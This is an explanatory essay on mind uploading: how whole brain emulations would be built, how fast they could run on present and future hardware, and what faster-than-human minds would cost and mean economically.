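# Mind uploading and the risk from people who think much faster than others

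## What is mind uploading, and what does it mean to think faster?

Mind uploading means making a working software copy of a particular person's brain. The copy is called a whole brain emulation, or emulation for short. It reproduces the internal causal workings of that brain, and so behaves as the person would. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, set out a detailed plan for doing so, which grew out of a 2007 workshop at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) reviewed the field again in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. They found substantial progress in the tools, but the closest approaches to a whole brain emulation were still in small animals such as worms, flies and larval fish.

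Unlike brain tissue, software can be sped up by running it on a faster computer. A person running as software might live through a year of thought while everyone else lived through an afternoon. Most reasons to worry about fast emulations start from that possibility.

### From a brain to a running model

Sandberg and Bostrom divide the work into scanning, translation and simulation.

To scan a brain, technicians would fix it chemically, cut it into sections some tens of nanometres thick and image every section, probably with an electron microscope. The images have to show individual synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. Most experts at the Oxford workshop thought this would take a resolution of about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. The procedure destroys the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom also considered ways of scanning a living brain, but judged them much harder. Dead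 tissue shows how neurons are connected better than it shows how they behave, so Zanichelli and colleagues would record the brain's activity before the scan, while the person is alive. Modellers could then fit the model to those recordings and check it against them.

Translation turns the images into a model. Programs trace each neuron through the stack of sections, find its synapses, sort the cells by type and estimate how strongly each synapse acts and how readily each cell fires. The result is a very large inventory of parts, with rules for how each part changes from one moment to the next. Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesize that this is nearly enough. If they are right, people could copy a mind without understanding how it produces intelligence or why a patch of cortex is laid out as it is. They would still need to know how the patch responds to signals.

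The hypothesis depends on a condition that Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. There must be some level of detail between the atom and the whole brain below which events don't affect what happens at coarser levels, much as the details of electric current in a chip don't affect the logic it carries out. The model can leave out everything below that level, but if no such level exists, Sandberg and Bostrom consider whole brain emulation infeasible. In an informal poll at the workshop, participants placed the level somewhere between networks of spiking neurons and the chemistry inside the cell, though two suspected that early emulations might also have to include the states of protein complexes.

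Once the brain model is built, it has to be run, and it would not stay healthy for long without a body and surroundings, real or simulated. In the setup Sandberg and Bostrom describe, the brain emulator sends motor signals to a second program, which turns them into movements of a virtual body. A third program works out what happens in the surrounding virtual world and sends back sights, sounds and touch. A robot could replace the virtual body. They note that sensory deprivation seems to damage people's thinking and perception within a few days. An emulation running at ten thousand times ordinary speed would experience three days in 26 seconds. It would therefore need surroundings that run about as fast as it does, which a virtual world could provide but a robot in an ordinary room could not.

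### Emulation and simulation

People often use "emulation" and "simulation" interchangeably, but Sandberg and Bostrom borrow a distinction from computer science. A simulation reproduces a system's outward behavior. An emulation also reproduces the internal chain of causes behind that behavior, at some chosen level of detail.

They give a stricter version too. Let x(t) be the state of the brain at time t, I the input it receives and O(t) its output. The brain follows some rule f for changing state and some rule g for producing output:

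x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and O(t) = g(x(t)).

A model has its own state X and its own rules F and G. It simulates the brain if, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs, it gives the same outputs to within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if, in addition, F is the same rule as f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

The problem with the strict version is that brains are very probably chaotic (even three connected neurons can be). A model that starts out even slightly different from the original will drift away from it, so no model could track a particular brain for long. Sandberg and Bostrom reply that brains are noisy anyway and still think well enough. A softer standard would require only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. An emulation that met this standard would say things the original might well have said, though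 it would not predict what the original will actually say.

Zanichelli and colleagues adopt the same distinction and illustrate it with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model picks up the writer's style and opinions, and may be very convincing on familiar subjects. But a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. If the model is asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make something up. An emulation would draw on the memory trace itself, or report that it had no such memory. The difference matters more the faster the copy runs, because a mind that lives through decades in a month will soon face situations its original never met, and an imitation built from someone's writings is likely to go wrong in those situations.

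Zanichelli and colleagues propose a threshold, called a minimal brain emulation, for how much of the brain a model must include to count as more than a simulation. They grade models on the accuracy of the wiring, the share of neurons present, the variety of cell types, the detail within each neuron, the handling of chemical signals that alter whole circuits, the length of the time steps, and plasticity, meaning the changes in connections by which a brain learns. The scale runs from models with invented wiring that cannot learn to models with complete, verified wiring whose connections grow and disappear as they do in life. A model over the threshold could still be a poor likeness, because fidelity is measured separately, by comparing the model's predictions with the living brain.

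Sandberg and Bostrom also separate questions about what an emulation does from questions about what it is. An emulation of an individual should keep most of that person's memories and skills, and at best would do the person's job and pass for the person among friends. They set aside whether it has experiences and whether it is the same person who was scanned. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, tentatively answer yes to both for a good enough emulation, though many philosophers would disagree. The discussion below assumes that an emulation acts as the person would, but leaves open whether it is conscious and whether it is the same person.

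### Speedup and subjective time

Sandberg and Bostrom count an emulation as successful if it behaves as the original would, "possibly with a speed difference". The speed can differ because the computer runs the model in steps, using the current state of every neuron to calculate its state a tiny fraction of a second later. If the computer completes ten seconds' worth of steps in one second of real time, the emulation does ten seconds of thinking in that second. Its neurons fire in the same order and pattern as they would at ordinary speed, so the emulation could find out how fast it was running only by looking at something outside the simulation.

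The speedup, S, is the number of years of experience an emulation has per calendar year. Subjective time is the time an emulation experiences, which is clock time multiplied by S. Bostrom and Shulman calculate the length of an experience the same way. Anyone who doubts that emulations experience anything can read subjective time as the amount of thinking an emulation does.

A biological human, whose mind runs on a living brain, has S = 1. An emulation could have a lower S, and Sandberg and Bostrom expect early ones to run slower than a living brain if computing power is the limiting factor. How high S could go is disputed, so the values below are illustrations, not forecasts.

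| Speedup (S) | Subjective time in one clock hour | In an eight-hour working day | In one calendar year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 hours | 40 hours | 5 years |
| 1,000 | 42 days | 11 months | 1,000 years |
| 10,000 | 1.1 years | 9.1 years | 10,000 years |
| 1,000,000 | 114 years | 913 years | 1,000,000 years |

These days and years count every hour. A faithful copy of a human brain would presumably need sleep and get bored, so it would work for considerably less of that time.

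The best-known descriptions of such a mind come from a passage in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which Milan quotes in full in *On the potential of superfast minds*. Bostrom writes that at a speedup of 10,000, an emulation would read a book in seconds and finish a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Both estimates are about right, since a book that takes ten hours to read would take 3.6 seconds, and a four-hour afternoon would amount to about 4.6 years, roughly the length of a doctorate. At a speedup of a million, he writes, the emulation would do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. Eight hours would give it 913 years, and a full millennium would take about 8 hours and 45 minutes.

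His other example is less accurate. A friend drops a teacup, and an emulation at a speedup of 10,000 watches it sink towards the carpet "over the course of several hours". An object falling from height h takes √(2h/g) seconds to land, where g is 9.81 metres per second squared. A fall from one metre takes 0.45 seconds, which would be about 75 minutes for the emulation. For the fall to last three hours, the cup would have to drop from nearly six metres, or the emulation would need a speedup of about 24,000. The correction doesn't change the point of the story, since 75 minutes is still long enough to order a new cup and read a paper before the old one lands.

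A mind is fast only in comparison with something else. Sandberg (2018), in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, a paper on the effects of faster computing, observes that nothing would change if everything sped up equally. If every person alive ran at 1,000 times biological speed, they would seem normal to one another and would notice only that physical processes, such as cups falling and crops growing, seemed slow. The advantage one person has over another depends on the ratio of their speedups. An emulation running at 10,000 times biological speed has the same tenfold lead over one running at 1,000 times as an emulation running at 10 times has over a biological human.

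The economist Robin Hanson noted early on, in his essay *If Uploads Come First*, that differences in speed could produce great differences in subjective age and experience. If two emulations are made from the same scan, and one runs at S = 1 and the other at S = 20, then after three years the first will have aged three subjective years and the second sixty.

Differences in speed also make conversation harder. Sandberg notes that the slowest participant sets the pace of any exchange, so fast systems have a reason to deal mostly with one another. If a biological human takes a minute to answer a question, the wait is equivalent to about a week for an emulation running at 10,000 times human speed.

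### Faster, more numerous, or able to do different things

Speed is only one way for a mind, or a group of minds, to be better at thinking. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, compares this to baking. A baker can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better ones. Similarly, a mind could do what people already do but faster, many more minds could be at work, or a mind could do intellectual work that people can't do in practice. Bostrom calls a mind of the first kind a speed superintelligence if it is extremely fast.

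Extra speed and extra people are easy to confuse because both get more thinking done per day. The reading-group notes use the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times ordinary speed finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at once finish only a little sooner than one, unless they find a clever way to divide the search. Adding people helps when they can work on different parts of a job at the same time, but even then they spend effort keeping each other informed. Groups bring a variety of knowledge and approaches, though the notes add that a single fast mind could try different approaches one after another.

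Thinking faster does not by itself make anyone capable of new kinds of thought. An emulation of a mediocre chess player running at S = 1,000 would still be a mediocre player, but with much more time to think about each move. It could also use some of that time to study chess, as a person could.

Suppose two negotiators have equal talent, the same training and the same files, but one is a biological human and the other is an emulation at S = 1,000. They break off at five in the afternoon and agree to meet again at nine the next morning. That gives the human an evening and a night's sleep, and the emulation 22 months, in which it can read everything the other side has ever published, draft a reply to each likely offer, and take several long holidays. Sandberg warns that differences in speed can turn into unfair differences in wealth or power. In its simplest form, the worry about fast emulations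 is that some people in a society will think far faster than the rest and may come to have power over them, without being any cleverer.

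## How fast could an emulated mind run?

Estimates of an emulation's top speed differ by a factor of about 200,000. In *The Age of Em*, a book about an economy run by emulations, Hanson (2016) argues that suitable hardware could run a mind about a million times faster than a brain does. In *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, djbinder (2026) expects about five times human speed on the kind of chip that AI companies use today. They roughly agree on how much calculation a neuron needs but assume very different hardware.

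### The case for a million

Neurons are slow compared with electronics. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom points out that a neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor runs at about two billion cycles a second. Nerve fibers carry signals at up to about 120 meters per second, and light travels 2.5 million times faster.

These ratios don't give a speedup by themselves, because a processor needs many cycles to work out what a neuron does. Hanson supposes that a circuit can compute a neuron's firing in 10,000 cycles. A neuron takes very roughly 10 milliseconds to respond to its inputs. At a speedup of a million, the circuit would have 10 nanoseconds, so each cycle could last only a picosecond (a trillionth of a second), which requires a rate of 1,000 gigahertz. Experimental transistors have reached about that frequency, but commercial processors run at a few gigahertz.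 At 3 gigahertz, 10,000 cycles take 3.3 microseconds, so the speedup is about 3,000.

The allowance of 10,000 cycles, or 1,000 per millisecond of brain time, looks reasonable. Zanichelli and colleagues put the Hodgkin-Huxley model, a standard set of equations for how a neuron produces a spike, at a few hundred to well over a thousand operations per millisecond. The more demanding assumption is that every neuron has its own circuit, so that all 86 billion can be computed at once.

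Hanson expects most emulations to run below the maximum speed, because running one faster takes proportionally more hardware. The typical emulation in his book runs at about 1,000 times human speed.

### Size and heat

The faster an emulation runs, the smaller its hardware has to be. If a signal takes 10 milliseconds to cross a living brain, it has to cross an emulation running at S = 1,000,000 in 10 nanoseconds, or it will arrive late and disrupt the timing of everything that depends on it. Light travels 3 meters in 10 nanoseconds, so the machine can be at most about 3 meters across. In general, the maximum width is 3,000 kilometers divided by S. Real machines would have to be smaller, since signals in glass fiber travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light and every switch adds a delay.

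Hanson's argument also depends on supplying the energy and removing the heat. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) reviews the hardware that researchers have used to simulate a small piece of cortex. The most efficient system it describes uses about 12 nanojoules per synaptic event, meaning one spike arriving at one synapse. A human brain has perhaps 170 trillion synapses. If each receives one spike per second, as djbinder assumes in the main calculation, the same efficiency would give the power figures below.

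| Speedup (S) | Time for a signal to cross | Greatest width of the machine | Power at 12 nanojoules per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 milliseconds | 600 km | 10 megawatts |
| 1,000 | 10 microseconds | 3 km | 2 gigawatts |
| 10,000 | 1 microsecond | 300 m | 20 gigawatts |
| 1,000,000 | 10 nanoseconds | 3 m | 2 terawatts |

Two terawatts is roughly half of the world's average electricity output, and the machine would release it all as heat in a space the size of a small room. A living brain runs on about 20 watts. Hardware as efficient as a brain would need 20 megawatts at S = 1,000,000, which is a lot of heat for a machine 3 meters across, but not absurd. Hanson proposes reversible computing, which saves energy by undoing intermediate steps instead of erasing them, and cooling pipes that take up about half the volume of a city of emulations. Reversible computers are still at the prototype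 stage. Without them or a comparable advance, energy use rules out a millionfold speedup and is a much tighter limit than the speed of light.

### Five times human speed on present chips

djbinder's estimate starts from one of two reference models that Zanichelli and colleagues used to work out hardware needs. Each neuron in this model has five electrically connected compartments, and each synapse briefly strengthens or weakens with use. A computer updates every part once per 0.1 milliseconds of brain time. At human speed, the neurons need 3 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations per second and the synapses 1.4 × 10¹⁹, so synapses account for about 98% of the work.

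djbinder measures the hardware in H100s, Nvidia chips made for AI. The H100 is fastest at multiplying large matrices, but a brain model of this kind does little of that. For the model's irregular arithmetic, djbinder puts the chip's speed at 6.7 × 10¹³ operations per second, so the model would need about 209,000 chips. Fetching every synapse from memory 10,000 times a second would take more, somewhere between 400,000 and a million.

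Most of that computing would be wasted. Neurons in the cortex fire one to five times a second, so more than 99.9% of the updates to a synapse happen when no spike has arrived. An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a spike reaches it, calculating in one step how far the synapse's state has decayed since the last spike. djbinder estimates that this would cut the computing for the whole model by a factor of 10 to 50. (The synapses alone would need several hundred times less computing, but the neurons still need an update at every step, and graphics chips are bad at fetching scattered data.) Storing numbers in 16 bits instead of 32 would double the rate of calculation. Adding the slower changes by which a brain learns would about double the computing needed. The model would then require between 3 × 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ operations per second.

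After these savings, the number of chips the emulation needs depends on memory. The computer has to hold the state of every synapse, active or not, and djbinder estimates that this takes 3 to 5 petabytes before any synapses are removed. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes. The central estimate of 20,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 10,000 to 40,000, assumes that programmers can delete a large share of the weakest synapses without harm, which nobody has validated in a realistic brain model. If they can't, the emulation needs close to 40,000.

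The time step then limits the speed. Each step covers 100 microseconds of brain time, so an emulation at speedup S has to finish each step in 100/S microseconds of clock time. With 20,000 chips, each chip simulates 4.3 million neurons. Each neuron takes about 345 operations per step, so a chip running at the H100's 16-bit rate of 1.3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second needs 11 microseconds per step.

| Speedup (S) | Clock time per step | Left after 11 microseconds of arithmetic |
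|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 microseconds | 89 microseconds |
| 5 | 20 microseconds | 9 microseconds |
| 10 | 10 microseconds | none |
| 100 | 1 microsecond | none |

At S = 5 there are 9 microseconds left for processing spikes and passing them between chips. At S = 10 the arithmetic alone takes too long. At S = 100 the whole step lasts about as long as a message takes to cross a fast network and return.

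djbinder did these calculations with a lot of help from the AI model Claude and calls them rough. The arithmetic holds up, but it leaves something out. At every step the chip has to read the state of each neuron from memory and write it back. Zanichelli and colleagues count at least four variables for a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron, so five compartments need about 20, or 40 bytes in 16-bit form. For 4.3 million neurons that comes to 172 megabytes, which is too much to keep in the small, fast memory inside the processor. Reading and writing it at the H100's 3 terabytes per second takes about 115 microseconds. On that count the emulation would run slightly slower than a living brain. Programmers could avoid much of the traffic by advancing each neuron several steps every time they load it, but only when they know that no new signal will reach it in the meantime.

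### Where the factor of 200,000 comes from

In 10 milliseconds of brain time, djbinder's model performs about 34,500 operations for each neuron, only about 3.5 times the 10,000 cycles Hanson allows.

The hardware behind each neuron differs far more. Hanson gives every neuron its own circuit running at 1,000 gigahertz. In djbinder's machine, 4.3 million neurons take turns on one chip, so each gets about 30 million operations per second, equivalent to a dedicated circuit running at 0.03 gigahertz. Hanson's hardware is therefore about 33,000 times faster per neuron. Multiplying that by 3.5, and by 1.7 for the time djbinder sets aside for communication, gives the full factor of 200,000.

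Both figures can therefore be right for the machines they refer to. Simulating the neurons in djbinder's model takes about 2,300 H100s for each unit of S, even ignoring memory and communication. A speedup of a million would take 2.3 billion H100s packed into 3 meters, so nobody will reach Hanson's figure with chips of this kind. Five times human speed isn't a physical limit either, since it assumes the smallest number of present-day chips that can hold the model.

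### Speeds that real simulations have reached

Human-scale simulations have so far run much slower than either estimate. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022) describes a simulation of 86 billion simplified neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics chips. Memory limited how many neurons each chip could hold, and all the chips had to wait for the slowest one. The speed also depended on how often the neurons fired. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) gives 65 seconds of computing per second of brain time at an average of 7 spikes per second, 78.8 seconds at 15 and 118.8 seconds at 30. The speed djbinder quotes, 1/120 of real time, is the slowest of these. Extending the trend down to one spike per second suggests about 50 seconds, which is still around 250 times slower than S = 5, even though the simulation used simpler neurons and not many fewer chips.

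Newer chips and better software should narrow that gap. But djbinder's figure of 11 microseconds assumes that the chips run at their peak rate, and brain simulations usually fall far short of it. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes of the Chinese supercomputer LineShine. The simulation sustained 24.4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, about 1% of those nodes' theoretical peak. It used the simplest kind of neuron model, so much of the machine's work was moving spikes around. A model with more arithmetic per neuron would probably use more of the hardware's capacity, though hardly all of it.

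Small networks have run much faster. The usual test is a model of the tissue under one square millimeter of cortex, with about 100,000 neurons and up to a billion synapses. *NeuroRing* (2026), a paper on specialized hardware for such models, explains that the test is hard because each neuron sends its spikes to so many others. When the model appeared in 2014, a computer needed several minutes to simulate one second. The results below come from Senk and colleagues, except for the single FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can reconfigure after manufacture. Lindqvist and Podobas programmed and tested that chip in *Fast Algorithms for Spiking Neural Network Simulation with FPGAs* (2024).

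| Year | Hardware | Speedup (S) |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 12 server nodes | 0.4 |
| 2019 | SpiNNaker, a machine built for brain models | 1 |
| 2021 | One graphics card | 1.4 |
| 2022 | 345 FPGAs | 4 |
| 2023 | One newer graphics card | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 35 FPGAs with a custom network | 20 |
| 2024 | One FPGA | about 1.3 |

In the fastest of these runs, each FPGA simulated fewer than 3,000 neurons. At that ratio, a human brain would need about 30 million FPGAs, and its long-range connections would slow the simulation. Senk and colleagues mention a model of 32 visual areas in the macaque brain, each based on the same small circuit, that still runs far slower than real time.

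BrainScaleS, a system developed in Heidelberg, goes furthest. It gives each neuron its own analog circuit, whose voltages obey equations like those of a real neuron but change 10,000 times faster. The system takes up an entire silicon wafer, but so far only a reduced version of the cortical model fits on it. *Scalable neuromorphic computing from autonomous spiking dynamics in a clockless reconfigurable chip* (2026) describes another experimental chip, which has no central clock and builds the delays between neurons into its wiring. Its shortest connections take 11.2 nanoseconds on average, compared with roughly a millisecond in a brain. This chip doesn't model any particular part of the brain, but both systems show that giving each neuron its own hardware can produce speedups in the range Hanson has in mind, at least in small networks.

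Some of these simulations use a shortcut that an emulation couldn't. Their wiring is random within statistical rules, so the computer can regenerate each connection when needed instead of storing it. This helped Feng and colleagues cut CerebroSim's memory use to 22% of the original in a test on a small part of the brain model. They also kept the strength of every synapse fixed. A particular person's memories presumably depend on connections that such rules couldn't regenerate, and those connections must be able to change.

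### More chips and looser timing

djbinder keeps the number of chips fixed because more of them would cost more. Someone willing to pay could add chips, and up to a point this works. When Feng and colleagues spread their whole-brain model over four times as many nodes, it ran about 3.8 times faster. With half a brain on the full machine the gains began to shrink, because each node finished its calculations before the messages had arrived.

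With 200,000 chips, ten times djbinder's number, the arithmetic would take about 1.1 microseconds per step. Each chip's neurons would also fit in its fast internal memory, which would remove the traffic problem. If the network added another microsecond, the emulation might run at nearly 50 times human speed. Ordinary programming methods would be too slow for this. Senk and colleagues point out that a graphics chip takes at least 2.5 microseconds to start each piece of work, and that one widely used simulator starts four pieces per step, which alone limits it to about ten times real time. At a hundred times real time, a step lasts one microsecond, and a modern network takes half of that to deliver a message.

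These limits assume that every chip waits for every other chip at every step. Brains don't require this, because their signals take time to travel. In CerebroSim the average delay between neurons is 76 steps, although the shortest is one. The simulator sends the urgent spikes first and uses the spare time to send others early. This method, combined with sending spikes only to the processors that need them, made the simulation 1.6 to 3.6 times as fast as with standard communication methods. An emulation could run faster still if its designers placed neurons with very short connections on the same chip. If every signal between chips had at least 10 steps to arrive, the chips would need to exchange messages only once every 10 steps, and a network delay of one microsecond would permit speedups of up to about 1,000.

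Chips can also run ahead without waiting for one another at every step. Feng, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *OACM*, had their processors synchronize only every few steps and record each neuron's recent states. If a spike arrives late, the program returns the affected neuron to its earlier state, recalculates its activity and sends out "anti-spikes" to cancel any spikes the neuron should not have fired. On a model of the marmoset brain, this method ran up to 1.4 times as fast as the simulator they started from. The gain is useful but small, and each correction requires extra computing.

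Waiting for messages therefore doesn't limit an emulation to five times human speed, or even to a hundred. The amount of hardware needed is a stricter limit. At S = 1,000, simulating the neurons alone would take 2.3 million H100s, even if all of them ran at their peak rate.

### Could a smaller model do the same thinking?

Much of the detail in a brain model may be unnecessary for thinking. Engineers could look for a substitute that needs less computation through distillation, which means training a neural network to reproduce what a larger model does. djbinder cites a 2020 estimate by Carlsmith that about 10¹⁵ operations per second could match what the brain accomplishes, which is several hundred times less than the detailed model needs. A distilled network would also consist largely of matrix multiplication, which an H100 can do at about 10¹⁵ operations per second. One chip might then do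 enough arithmetic to run a mind at human speed, and a large cluster might do enough for thousands of times that speed, but communication delays would prevent a single mind from using all of it.

It is far from clear that distillation would work. If the brain divides neatly into regions, engineers could train a separate network for each region on the spikes entering and leaving it, and the detailed emulation would supply plenty of data. Training only on the person's behavior would provide far less information per hour. djbinder guesses that distillation could capture the next few seconds of someone's responses at a tolerable cost, but is much less confident that it could capture how the person's memories and beliefs change over months or years. To learn that, the network might need data from the original emulation living through those years, and at S = 5 a decade of experience takes two years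 to produce.

A network trained only to match behavior would also be a simulation rather than an emulation. Like the language model trained on a diary, it would probably go wrong in unfamiliar situations. Distilling brain regions one at a time is more promising because it would keep some of the original's internal structure, but nobody has tried it on a brain model that behaves like a person.

### First emulations and mature ones

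The first emulation will probably run on chips designed for other purposes. If it needs about as much detail as djbinder assumes, present hardware would run it at between slightly below human speed and five times human speed, or perhaps a few tens of times human speed for an owner with hundreds of thousands of chips and excellent software. Hardware will have improved by the time anyone has a brain model to run. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak arithmetic speed has grown about threefold every two years, memory bandwidth 1.6-fold, and the bandwidth between chips only 1.4-fold. Twenty more years at these rates would multiply memory bandwidth by about 110 and the bandwidth between chips by about 29. Since brain models depend heavily on moving data, their speed would probably grow at a rate closer to those of the two bandwidths than to that of arithmetic.

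A larger uncertainty is how much of the brain's detail an emulation must include. Depending on the level of detail, Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates of the computing needed to emulate a human in real time ran from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations per second, and Zanichelli and colleagues don't think anyone can narrow the range yet. If each neuron needs hundreds of compartments instead of five, the arithmetic per neuron grows in proportion, and the first emulation could be many times slower than a person. If simple neuron models are enough, it could be faster than djbinder expects. A first emulation at S = 1,000 would require both a simple model and a very large stock of computers.

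Much higher speeds become plausible once engineers know which details matter and can build chips specifically for emulation. Senk and colleagues think FPGA-style designs could run the small cortical model at 100 times real time if manufacturers used finer chip-making processes, and BrainScaleS already runs its smaller network at 10,000 times real time. Extending BrainScaleS to a whole brain would take more than 860,000 wafers at its present density and about 20 gigawatts, the output of about twenty large nuclear reactors. Speedups of 1,000 to 10,000 times therefore look achievable for a mature technology, provided engineers can pack circuits more densely and use much less energy per synaptic event. A speedup of a million times is much more speculative. It would need circuits hundreds of times faster than today's processors and about 100,000 times less energy per event than BrainScaleS uses,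 and the whole brain would have to fit in a machine 3 meters wide.

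## What would speed cost, and who would get it?

On 2026 chips, an emulation running at five times human speed would cost about $350 million a year, which hardly anyone could pay. But computing has usually become cheaper, and if an emulation ever costs less to run than a skilled worker earns, it will affect even people who could never afford one. Who gains will then depend on how the price of an emulation rises with its speed and on who owns the computers.

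### Why the price should rise in step with speed

By Hanson's basic rule, an emulation that thinks twice as fast costs about twice as much to run per hour of real time. A brain consists of billions of slow parts working at once, and one fast circuit can simulate many neurons by taking them in turn. To double the emulation's speed, its owner buys twice as many circuits and assigns half as many neurons to each. The same thought then takes twice the hardware for half the time, so an hour of subjective time costs about the same as before.

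On his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson guesses that cost rises in proportion to speed up to perhaps a million times human speed. Above that, each extra 1% of speed adds more than 1% to the cost, and this premium grows without limit as the emulation nears the fastest feasible speed, perhaps a billion times human speed. *Scales*, a chapter of *The Age of Em*, calls the point where proportionality ends the "top cheap" speed, and says that energy and cooling could lower it. On present hardware they certainly would. Spreading a mind over more chips also adds some communication overhead, though CerebroSim at first lost only about 5% of its efficiency this way.

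Memory follows a different rule. In Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, the example is of two emulations, Anna and Ben. Anna runs twice as fast as Ben and needs about twice the computing, but both need the same amount of memory to hold the contents of a brain. If memory costs m per hour, and computing costs c per hour at human speed, then:

cost per clock hour = m + cS

cost per subjective hour = c + m/S

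When the speed S is large, memory adds little to the cost, so halving the speed nearly halves the total. At S = m/c, memory and computing cost the same, and halving the speed saves only a quarter. Slowing down further saves little, so Hanson takes m/c as roughly the slowest speed worth running. From the prices of computing and storage, his middle estimate of m/c is one ten-billionth of human speed, at which an emulation would have lived for about a year since the universe began.

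That estimate relies on cheap storage. An emulation can run only while its state is in fast memory, and today's AI chips combine memory and computing in one package. A first emulation would probably need 20,000 chips, mostly to hold its synapses, and they would cost the same at S = 1 as at S = 5. Someone who wanted a slower, cheaper emulation would have to run it at S = 5 for an hour, save it to disk and let others use the chips for the next four hours.

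### Bosses, workers and retirees

With prices proportional to speed, people would buy only as much speed as each job justified. Hanson said in io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?* that very cheap emulations might run at a thousandth of human speed, while others costing a billion times more ran at a million times human speed. An emulation steering a supertanker could run slowly, but one controlling tiny, fast machinery would have to run fast. Retired emulations could live very cheaply by running slowly.

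In *Variations*, another chapter of the book, the first emulations run near human speed, but there is an early shift to speeds within a factor of four of 1,000 times human speed. Hanson chooses that figure partly so that workers can complete a career before the economy changes too much. He expects an economy of emulations to double in size every month or so, and if careers lasted through many doublings, workers' jobs would keep changing. At S = 1,000, a month gives 83 years of experience, enough for a whole career. This reason for running fast would be weaker if the economy grew more slowly.

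Hanson expects speeds to cluster at a few standard values, each about eight times the last, because conversation is slow between people who run at different speeds. He expects these clusters to become social classes. Managers would be faster than the people they manage, because a fast manager can keep track of more subordinates and has more time to think before a negotiation. He imagines a single very fast emulation doing the work of a large firm's top thousand managers and owning much of the firm. Junior managers would speed up temporarily to meet with this boss.

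Hanson also expects faster emulations to be richer, which doesn't follow from the cost rule alone. An emulation at S = 1,000 can earn 1,000 times as much per calendar year as one at S = 1, but its hardware also costs 1,000 times as much. If both save a tenth of what they earn, they save the same amount per year they experience, but the faster one saves 1,000 times as much per calendar year. It can use that money to buy land and shares from people who live more slowly.

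All of this is economic reasoning about a society that has never existed, and Hanson deliberately assumes strong competition and little regulation. The part about bosses depends least on the details, because large organizations already pay heavily for good decisions at the top and would have an obvious use for a manager who could do more thinking each day.

### The price in 2026

Renting 20,000 chips at $2 per chip per hour costs $40,000 an hour. The table extends this calculation to the larger machines that higher speeds would need. The last row is a minimum because it covers only the arithmetic for simulating the neurons.

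| Speedup (S) | H100-equivalents | Cost per calendar year | Cost per subjective hour | Cost per subjective year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | $350 million | $40,000 | $350 million |
| 5 | 20,000 | $350 million | $8,000 | $70 million |
| nearly 50 | 200,000 | $3.5 billion | about $8,000 | about $70 million |
| 1,000 | at least 2.3 million | at least $40 billion | at least $4,600 | at least $40 million |

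From S = 5 upward the price per subjective hour stays roughly level, as Hanson's rule predicts.

Two dollars an hour is now a low rent for a chip. H100s rented for $2.74 an hour in transactions, and the median advertised rate in mid-October was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At $2.74, an emulation at S = 5 would cost $480 million a year, or $96 million per subjective year. The number of chips is less certain than the rent. At $2 an hour each, 10,000 to 40,000 chips would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour.

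An hour of the emulation's thinking costs 40 times as much at S = 5, and 200 times as much at S = 1, as an hour of work from a professional who charges $200. The real gap is wider because the emulation's hardware also costs money while it sleeps. If it works eight hours out of every 24 it experiences, each working hour at S = 5 costs $24,000. To avoid paying for the other 16 hours, Hanson suggested to io9 that a rested emulation could be copied in the morning and the copy ended after eight hours of work. That cuts the hardware cost per working hour by two-thirds, but everything the copy learned that day is lost.

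Nobody would pay these prices for ordinary work. A government or a very large company might pay them to emulate one exceptional scientist, and a dying billionaire might pay them to survive in some form. $1 billion would pay for less than three years of running an emulation, and $10 billion would pay for about 28 years, or more than 140 subjective years at S = 5. Scanning the brain would probably cost billions more with today's microscopes.

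Chips would be scarce as well as expensive. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Google holds about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total. The full 20 million could run 1,000 emulations. Epoch AI also estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025. Yearly additions have been growing about 2.5-fold, so the stock should have passed 40 million during 2026. That is enough for about 2,000 emulations if the chips did nothing else, or 20 if emulations got 1% of the chips. At S = 5, the 2,000 emulations would do as much thinking as 10,000 people. At S = 1,000, the same chips could run no more than 17 emulations.

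These counts are rough, partly because Epoch AI converts other chips into H100-equivalents by their speed at 8-bit arithmetic, while the main limit for an emulation would be memory. If additions kept growing at the same rate until the end of 2030, the world would have about 2 billion H100-equivalents, enough for around 100,000 emulations. Emulating every living person would take 160 trillion H100-equivalents. That would require brain models that need far less computing hardware, or much better hardware, and probably both.

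### What happens to wages when the price falls

At S = 5, even an emulation that never sleeps can't compete with the $200 professional until the price of a subjective hour falls 40-fold. That would take about 11 years if the price halved every two years, but it may not fall so steadily. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported in 2026 that H100 rental prices had risen 40% as AI companies competed for chips.

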